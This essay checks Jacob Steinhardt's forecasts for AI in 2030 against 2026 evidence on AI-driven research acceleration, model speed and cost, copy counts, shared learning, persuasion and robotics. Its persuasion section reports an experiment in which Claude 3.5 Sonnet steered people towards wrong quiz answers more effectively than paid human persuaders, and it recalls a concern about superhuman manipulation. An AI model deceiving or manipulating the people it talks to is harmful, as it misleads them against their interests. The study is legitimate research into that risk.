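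Nevertheless, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that, by OpenAI's count, agents do three days of work for each day a human researcher does. Some researchers' agents use up to $23,000 of computation a day.

If models could also choose the experiments and judge the results, Steinhardt's division of labour would be out of date. METR tested this in its November update by asking models to design new AI evaluations, but its researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR did rate designs from recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from clearly below it a year earlier. In another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's Matt Putz expects trends in this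 kind of work to stay hard to establish because there are so few tasks and only human opinion to score them.

This weakness in judgment is the main reason Steinhardt's division of labour still holds. He expected write-ups that were "high-quality (but potentially unreliable)", so someone would have to check them. Running an experiment is largely checkable, since developers can test whether the code works. They have no quick way to score a model's judgment about whether the experiment was worth running or whether its result supports the write-up's claims, so that judgment is hard to train.

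### Has AI sped up AI research?

Many fast assistants could speed up the whole field even if they lack good judgment. METR investigated this at Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times). METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the speedup.

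The public case for acceleration rests largely on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence of the cause. The estimate depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check METR's conclusion. But METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that the finding reflects wishful thinking.

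A doubling is also much less than one would expect from the amount of work agents do. OpenAI warns that research has many bottlenecks, so overall progress will probably lag behind its counts of code and experiments. That fits Steinhardt's point that simulated workers still have to wait for experiments to run.

### Kokotajlo's two objections

In an early comment, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 scenario, expected models that could work reliably for a day to progress quickly to weeks, then months, then no limit. On METR's tasks, the 50% horizon passed an eight-hour day in February 2026 and reached about a week by the autumn. At the old doubling time of seven months, the step from a day to a week would have taken 16 months.

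That is faster than the old trend but still a steady exponential, whereas Kokotajlo expected the limit to disappear. But his prediction was conditional on models working reliably on diverse tasks, and 50% success on software tasks does not meet that condition. Internal 80% horizons are about ten minutes, so his prediction has not really been tested.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, gives a different reason to expect the prediction to come true in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. An hour of debugging is hard to divide among people, because each step depends on the last. A month-long project can usually be divided well, and one that takes years nearly always can. So once agents can consistently do 80-hour tasks, some could plan and assign work while others carried it out, and together they might make progress on a project of any size. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because dividing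 a six-month project precisely enough for workers who don't know the wider aim might take two months.

Kokotajlo also made the other early objection, that AI-driven research would bring GPT2030's abilities before 2030. Several of them did arrive early, but mostly through ordinary progress, including new methods for training models to reason. Models won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad and beat every team at the ICPC before October 2025, when the acceleration that METR measured began.

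The objection is stronger for what comes next. Steinhardt's reply about double counting holds only while AI's contribution grows smoothly, and a doubling of the pace within a year breaks sharply from the trend. If METR is right about the size and cause of that increase, Kokotajlo was also right about the mechanism, which began operating before 2027.

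## Speed, number of copies and shared learning

How much AI agents can speed up research depends partly on how fast each one works and how many a company can run. Steinhardt made numerical forecasts of both. Speed is easier to check, because any customer can time a model's output.

### Tokens a second

Steinhardt estimated that humans think at about 8 tokens a second, which GPT-4 matched almost exactly in April 2023. His median forecast of five times human speed is therefore about 42 tokens a second. He also said a developer could reach 125 times human speed by using its chips less efficiently.

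Leading models reached the median in 2026 at their standard prices. Artificial Analysis has measured GPT-6 Astra at both 39 and 54 tokens a second, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 53 for Claude Opus 5. Such readings vary over time. One version of GPT-4 slowed from about 50 to 20 tokens a second after its release.

Customers can also pay for more speed. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* lists a median of 84 tokens a second for Astra's fast mode on live traffic. Models can run much faster on chips from Cerebras. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced up to 750 tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol on these chips, and Edwards (2026), in *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips*, reported more than 1,000 for a specialised coding model. An open model, gpt-oss-120B, had already reached about 3,000 tokens a second in mid-2025, according to SiliconANGLE's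 *Cerebras delivers blazing speed for OpenAI's new open-model* (2025).

| | Tokens a second | Multiple of human thinking speed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, April 2023 | 8 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard price | 39 to 54 | 5 to 6 |
| Forecast for 2030, median | 42 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, fast mode | 84 | 10 |
| Forecast for 2030, top of range | 167 | 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast mode | up to 750 | 90 |
| Forecast for 2030, with less efficient use of chips | 1,040 | 125 |
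| gpt-oss-120B on Cerebras chips | about 3,000 | 360 |

The figure of 380 words a minute is a rough measure of human thinking speed. People think in fragments of language, and the research behind the figure counted only those fragments. If people spelled out the same thoughts in full sentences, they would produce about 4,200 words a minute, or 93 tokens a second. Astra at its standard price runs at only about half that speed.

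Tokens per second is also a poor guide to how soon a model finishes a job, because the model may write thousands of tokens of hidden reasoning before it answers. Artificial Analysis found that Astra took 267 seconds to begin its final answer, and 22 minutes per task on the company's main set of tests. At 39 tokens per second, Astra could write about 10,000 tokens in 267 seconds, the equivalent of 21 minutes of human thinking.

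Time per finished task is a better measure of speed than tokens per second, because a model that needs fewer tokens can finish sooner even if it writes them more slowly. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* reports that Astra got better results than earlier models on several tests with substantially fewer tokens.

Hidden reasoning also weakens Steinhardt's case for a speed near five times human. He expected diminishing benefits beyond that point, and one incentive he listed was outpacing a human reader. Nobody has to keep up with hidden reasoning, so users still benefit when models generate it faster.

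### What extra speed costs

The 125-fold case depends on a rule that Steinhardt derived in *How fast can we perform a forward pass*. If a developer accepts *k* times less total output from its chips, each copy of the model can run *k*² times faster.

To produce a token, a model carries out many matrix multiplications, one after another. Developers can cut each matrix into square blocks and give each block to a different chip. Smaller blocks take less time, but below a certain size the chip spends longer fetching numbers from memory than multiplying them. If *R* is the smallest block width that keeps a chip fully busy, *L* the number of multiplications and *C* the chip's speed, then the time per token is proportional to *LR*³/*C*.

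If the developer shrinks both the block width and the batch of requests that each chip handles together by a factor of *k*, each chip has 1/*k*³ as much arithmetic to do. It works at 1/*k* of its full speed, so it finishes in 1/*k*² of the time. If *k* is 5, the model runs 25 times faster and each token costs five times as much.

Delays in memory and networks eventually stop this from working. For a large cluster of A100s, Nvidia's leading chip in 2020, Steinhardt estimated 4 to 5 microseconds per multiplication. A model with 160 multiplications would then take 0.7 milliseconds per token, or about 1,400 tokens a second. But about 1.5 microseconds of each multiplication is delay that smaller blocks can't remove, so the rule could make this cluster only about three times faster.

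Commercial services start from much lower speeds, so they have more room to trade efficiency for speed. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates that a multiplication takes at least about 100 microseconds if it uses the hardware efficiently. At 200 multiplications per token, that limits a model to 50 tokens a second, which is close to what companies offer at standard prices.

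If prices followed costs, a 2.5-fold speedup would cost about 1.6 times as much under the rule. OpenAI's *Fast mode* offers GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 2.5 times the standard speed for twice the price. Anthropic's *Fast mode* offers the same speedup on Claude Fable 5.2 for $80 per million output tokens, twice the standard price of $40 listed in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

OpenAI announced Ultrafast at up to 14 times the standard speed. For a 14-fold speedup, the rule implies 3.7 times the standard price. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists Ultrafast at six times the standard price for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, Ultrafast is three times the standard price until the end of February 2027 and six times after that.

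Speed therefore costs more than Steinhardt's rule implies but still rises faster than price. It grows roughly as price to the power of 1.3 in the fast modes and 1.5 in Ultrafast, compared with 2 under the rule. This test is loose because companies charge what customers will pay and the advertised speeds are maximums. The 14-fold figure also comes from an older model on Cerebras chips, whose different design accounts for some of the speed.

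### Counting the copies

The estimate of 1.8 million years of work starts from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Training it took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation), and producing one token takes 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP, so the same amount of computation could produce about 9 × 10^11 tokens. A person thinking at 500 tokens a minute, day and night, would need 3,400 years to produce that many. Steinhardt called this the training overhang.

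He then scaled the figure up to 2030. He had two forecasts for the largest training run, 4.7 × 10^28 and 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP, and chose a value between them, 10^28. This is about 33,000 times the computation used to train GPT-3. According to the Chinchilla scaling law, DeepMind's 2022 result on how to divide training computation between model size and data, both should grow with the square root of computation. Larger models also take more computation to run, so the overhang grows only as fast as the data, by a factor of about 180 (the square root of 33,000). This raises the figure to 620,000 years. GPT-3 was also four times larger than the law recommends, and correcting for that gives 2.5 million years.

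Steinhardt then lowered the estimate to account for scarce data. The overhang would grow only eightfold from GPT-3 if high-quality text were a hard limit, but it might grow 300-fold if developers generated artificial text at extra cost. He settled on 100-fold. However, 3,400 × 4 × 100 is about 1.4 million, not 1.8 million. The difference is small compared with his range of 0.4 to 10 million.

His claim that the copies would finish this work in 2.4 months has a bigger problem, because they would need more machines than the training run used. The work takes as much computation as training did, so on the same machines, at the same efficiency, it would take just as long, however fast each copy works. Elsewhere in the forecast, Steinhardt assumes that training lasts up to 1.2 years. A training run of that length would use enough machines to run about 1.5 million copies at human speed, and the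 developer would need six times as many machines to finish the work in 2.4 months.

Tom Davidson, who models how quickly AI could accelerate its own development, found a separate error. The LessWrong copy of the forecast says that a developer could replace 1.8 million agents running at five times human speed with 360,000 agents running at 125 times human speed. The correct number is 14,400, because under the *k*² rule one copy that is *k*² times faster replaces *k*³ ordinary copies. Here *k* is 5, so 1.8 million is divided by 125. Each of the 14,400 agents would do a year of human work in three days, but together they would produce a fifth as much per day as the original group. The 360,000 agents would have produced five times as much as the original group on the same chips. Steinhardt corrected the version on his own blog.

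### Is training size still the right basis?

Training compute would have to grow about 2.8 times a year to go from GPT-3's level to 10^28 FLOP in ten years. At that rate, the largest runs would use about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in late 2026. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, is ahead of that path, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. Anthropic is behind it. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 used under 10^26 FLOP. To reach 10^28 FLOP by mid-2030, training runs would have to grow from late 2026 by about 2.4 times a year if they start at Grok 4's size, or 3.7 times a year if they start at 10^26.

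Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. That helps explain how models reached several abilities forecast for 2030 with a small fraction of the computation Steinhardt expected.

A smaller training run can still correspond to as many years of work if the model needs less compute to run. Training on a token takes about three times as much compute as producing one, so 1.8 million years of work corresponds to about 160 trillion training tokens. A run of 10^26 FLOP could cover that many if the model needed about 2 × 10^11 FLOP to produce each token, a little over half of GPT-3's requirement. The leading American companies rarely publish these figures, but Alibaba trained its open Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens in 2025, equivalent to 410,000 years of work. Steady growth towards Steinhardt's forecast would have reached 480,000 years by late 2026, so this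 part of the forecast looks roughly on course.

But the size of one training run is now a poor guide to how many machines a company has. A million chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would finish a run of 10^26 operations in about three days. Steinhardt recognised that a company could buy more machines after training, and thought this might raise the number of copies tenfold.

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Epoch AI, 2025) uses a more direct method, starting from the computing power available for running models. It concludes that OpenAI could already run tens of millions of digital workers, but only on a narrow set of tasks. This figure is only loosely comparable with Steinhardt's 1.5 million copies, because a digital worker isn't the same unit as a copy thinking at human speed. Still, it suggests that his estimate for 2030 was too low, and that the range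 of tasks models can do is a tighter limit than the number of copies.

### Learning from users

Steinhardt, crediting Geoffrey Hinton, argued that copies of a model could share what they learn because they all have the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each copy would work out a small change to its weights from its own conversations and send it to a central server, which would average the changes and apply the result to every copy. Developers already average such changes over millions of examples at a time in training, with little loss of efficiency. A million copies learning at human speed would gain about 2,500 years of experience a day. One reader estimated this at roughly a third of what all the world's PhD students put in daily.

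Steinhardt calculated that about 250 million daily users would keep a million copies busy. OpenAI has probably passed that threshold. Its *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users, so only about one in five would have to be active on a given day to reach 250 million. His calculation also assumed about 2,900 tokens per user per day, less than a third of what Astra can write before giving a single answer.

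The models have enough users but don't learn from them in this way. Artificial Analysis lists Astra's knowledge as ending in April 2026, five months before its release, and conversations with users don't update it. Companies do train later models on some conversations, so some learning is shared, but between releases rather than daily. OpenAI has also stopped offering new customers fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's weights using the customer's own data.

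Cursor comes closer to the shared learning Steinhardt forecast. The company's coding tool suggests a programmer's next edit, and *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) describes updating the model behind these suggestions several times a day, based on which ones users accept. Most conversations lack such a quick and clear signal.

One early reader of the forecast thought "human-equivalent years" was the wrong unit for this kind of learning. People who study a subject look for gaps in their knowledge, follow a question for months and connect it with other topics, while a model answering questions does none of this. Users also tend to ask for things they expect the model to do well, so it gets the least practice at the tasks it does worst.

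Reinforcement learning is a partial answer to the objection. Developers can run many copies of a model on problems it often fails, then use the results to update a single set of weights. This is close to the parallel learning Steinhardt described, but it happens before release and without users.

### Persuasion

Steinhardt worried that GPT2030 could become far better at manipulation than any person by practising on its users. Con artists are good at tricking people because they have practised on hundreds of victims, and GPT2030 could practise on millions.

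Models have become persuasive without practising on users in this way. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) had people take an online quiz while a persuader tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus for succeeding. Participants chose the answer Claude suggested about 68% of the time, and the one a human suggested about 60% of the time. Claude was more persuasive than the humans with both right and wrong answers.

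Both sides had money at stake, so this is stronger evidence than an opinion survey. However, the human persuaders were ordinary participants, not con artists or professional negotiators, and it is easier to change someone's quiz answer than a belief they care about. The experiment shows that a 2024 model could out-argue typical people in a short written exchange. Current models are probably better, but an eight-point lead over amateurs falls far short of the superhuman manipulation Steinhardt had in mind.

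### Unfamiliar data and robots

General-purpose models handle fewer kinds of data than Steinhardt expected. Astra and Claude Opus 5 accept text and images and produce text. One likely reason is that reasoning training gave developers another way to improve their models when ordinary text became scarce, so they had less need for data such as astronomical images or network traffic.

Specialised models have gone further. The Arc Institute trained Evo 2, released in 2025, on about 9 trillion letters of DNA. The same year, Google and Yale University trained C2S-Scale, a language model, on records of which genes are active in individual cells. It predicted that the drug silmitasertib would make tumour cells more visible to the immune system under certain conditions, and laboratory tests on human cells supported this. C2S-Scale combines biology with ordinary language, as Steinhardt predicted, but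 he expected the leading general model to do this.

Steinhardt was more cautious about robots. He gave a 40% chance that a system could build a 1:8 model of the Ferrari 312 T4 from instructions written for people, a task taken from a Metaculus question. No robot appears to have done this publicly. The robotics company Physical Intelligence reported in *π0.5* (2025) that one of its models could control robots to tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not seen in training.

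Tidying requires less precision than assembly. A plate can go almost anywhere in a sink, but a small screw has to go into its hole, and one badly fitted part can spoil later steps. Practicing assembly is also expensive, because every failed attempt takes up a real robot and may break parts. With more than three years left, 40% still seems reasonable.
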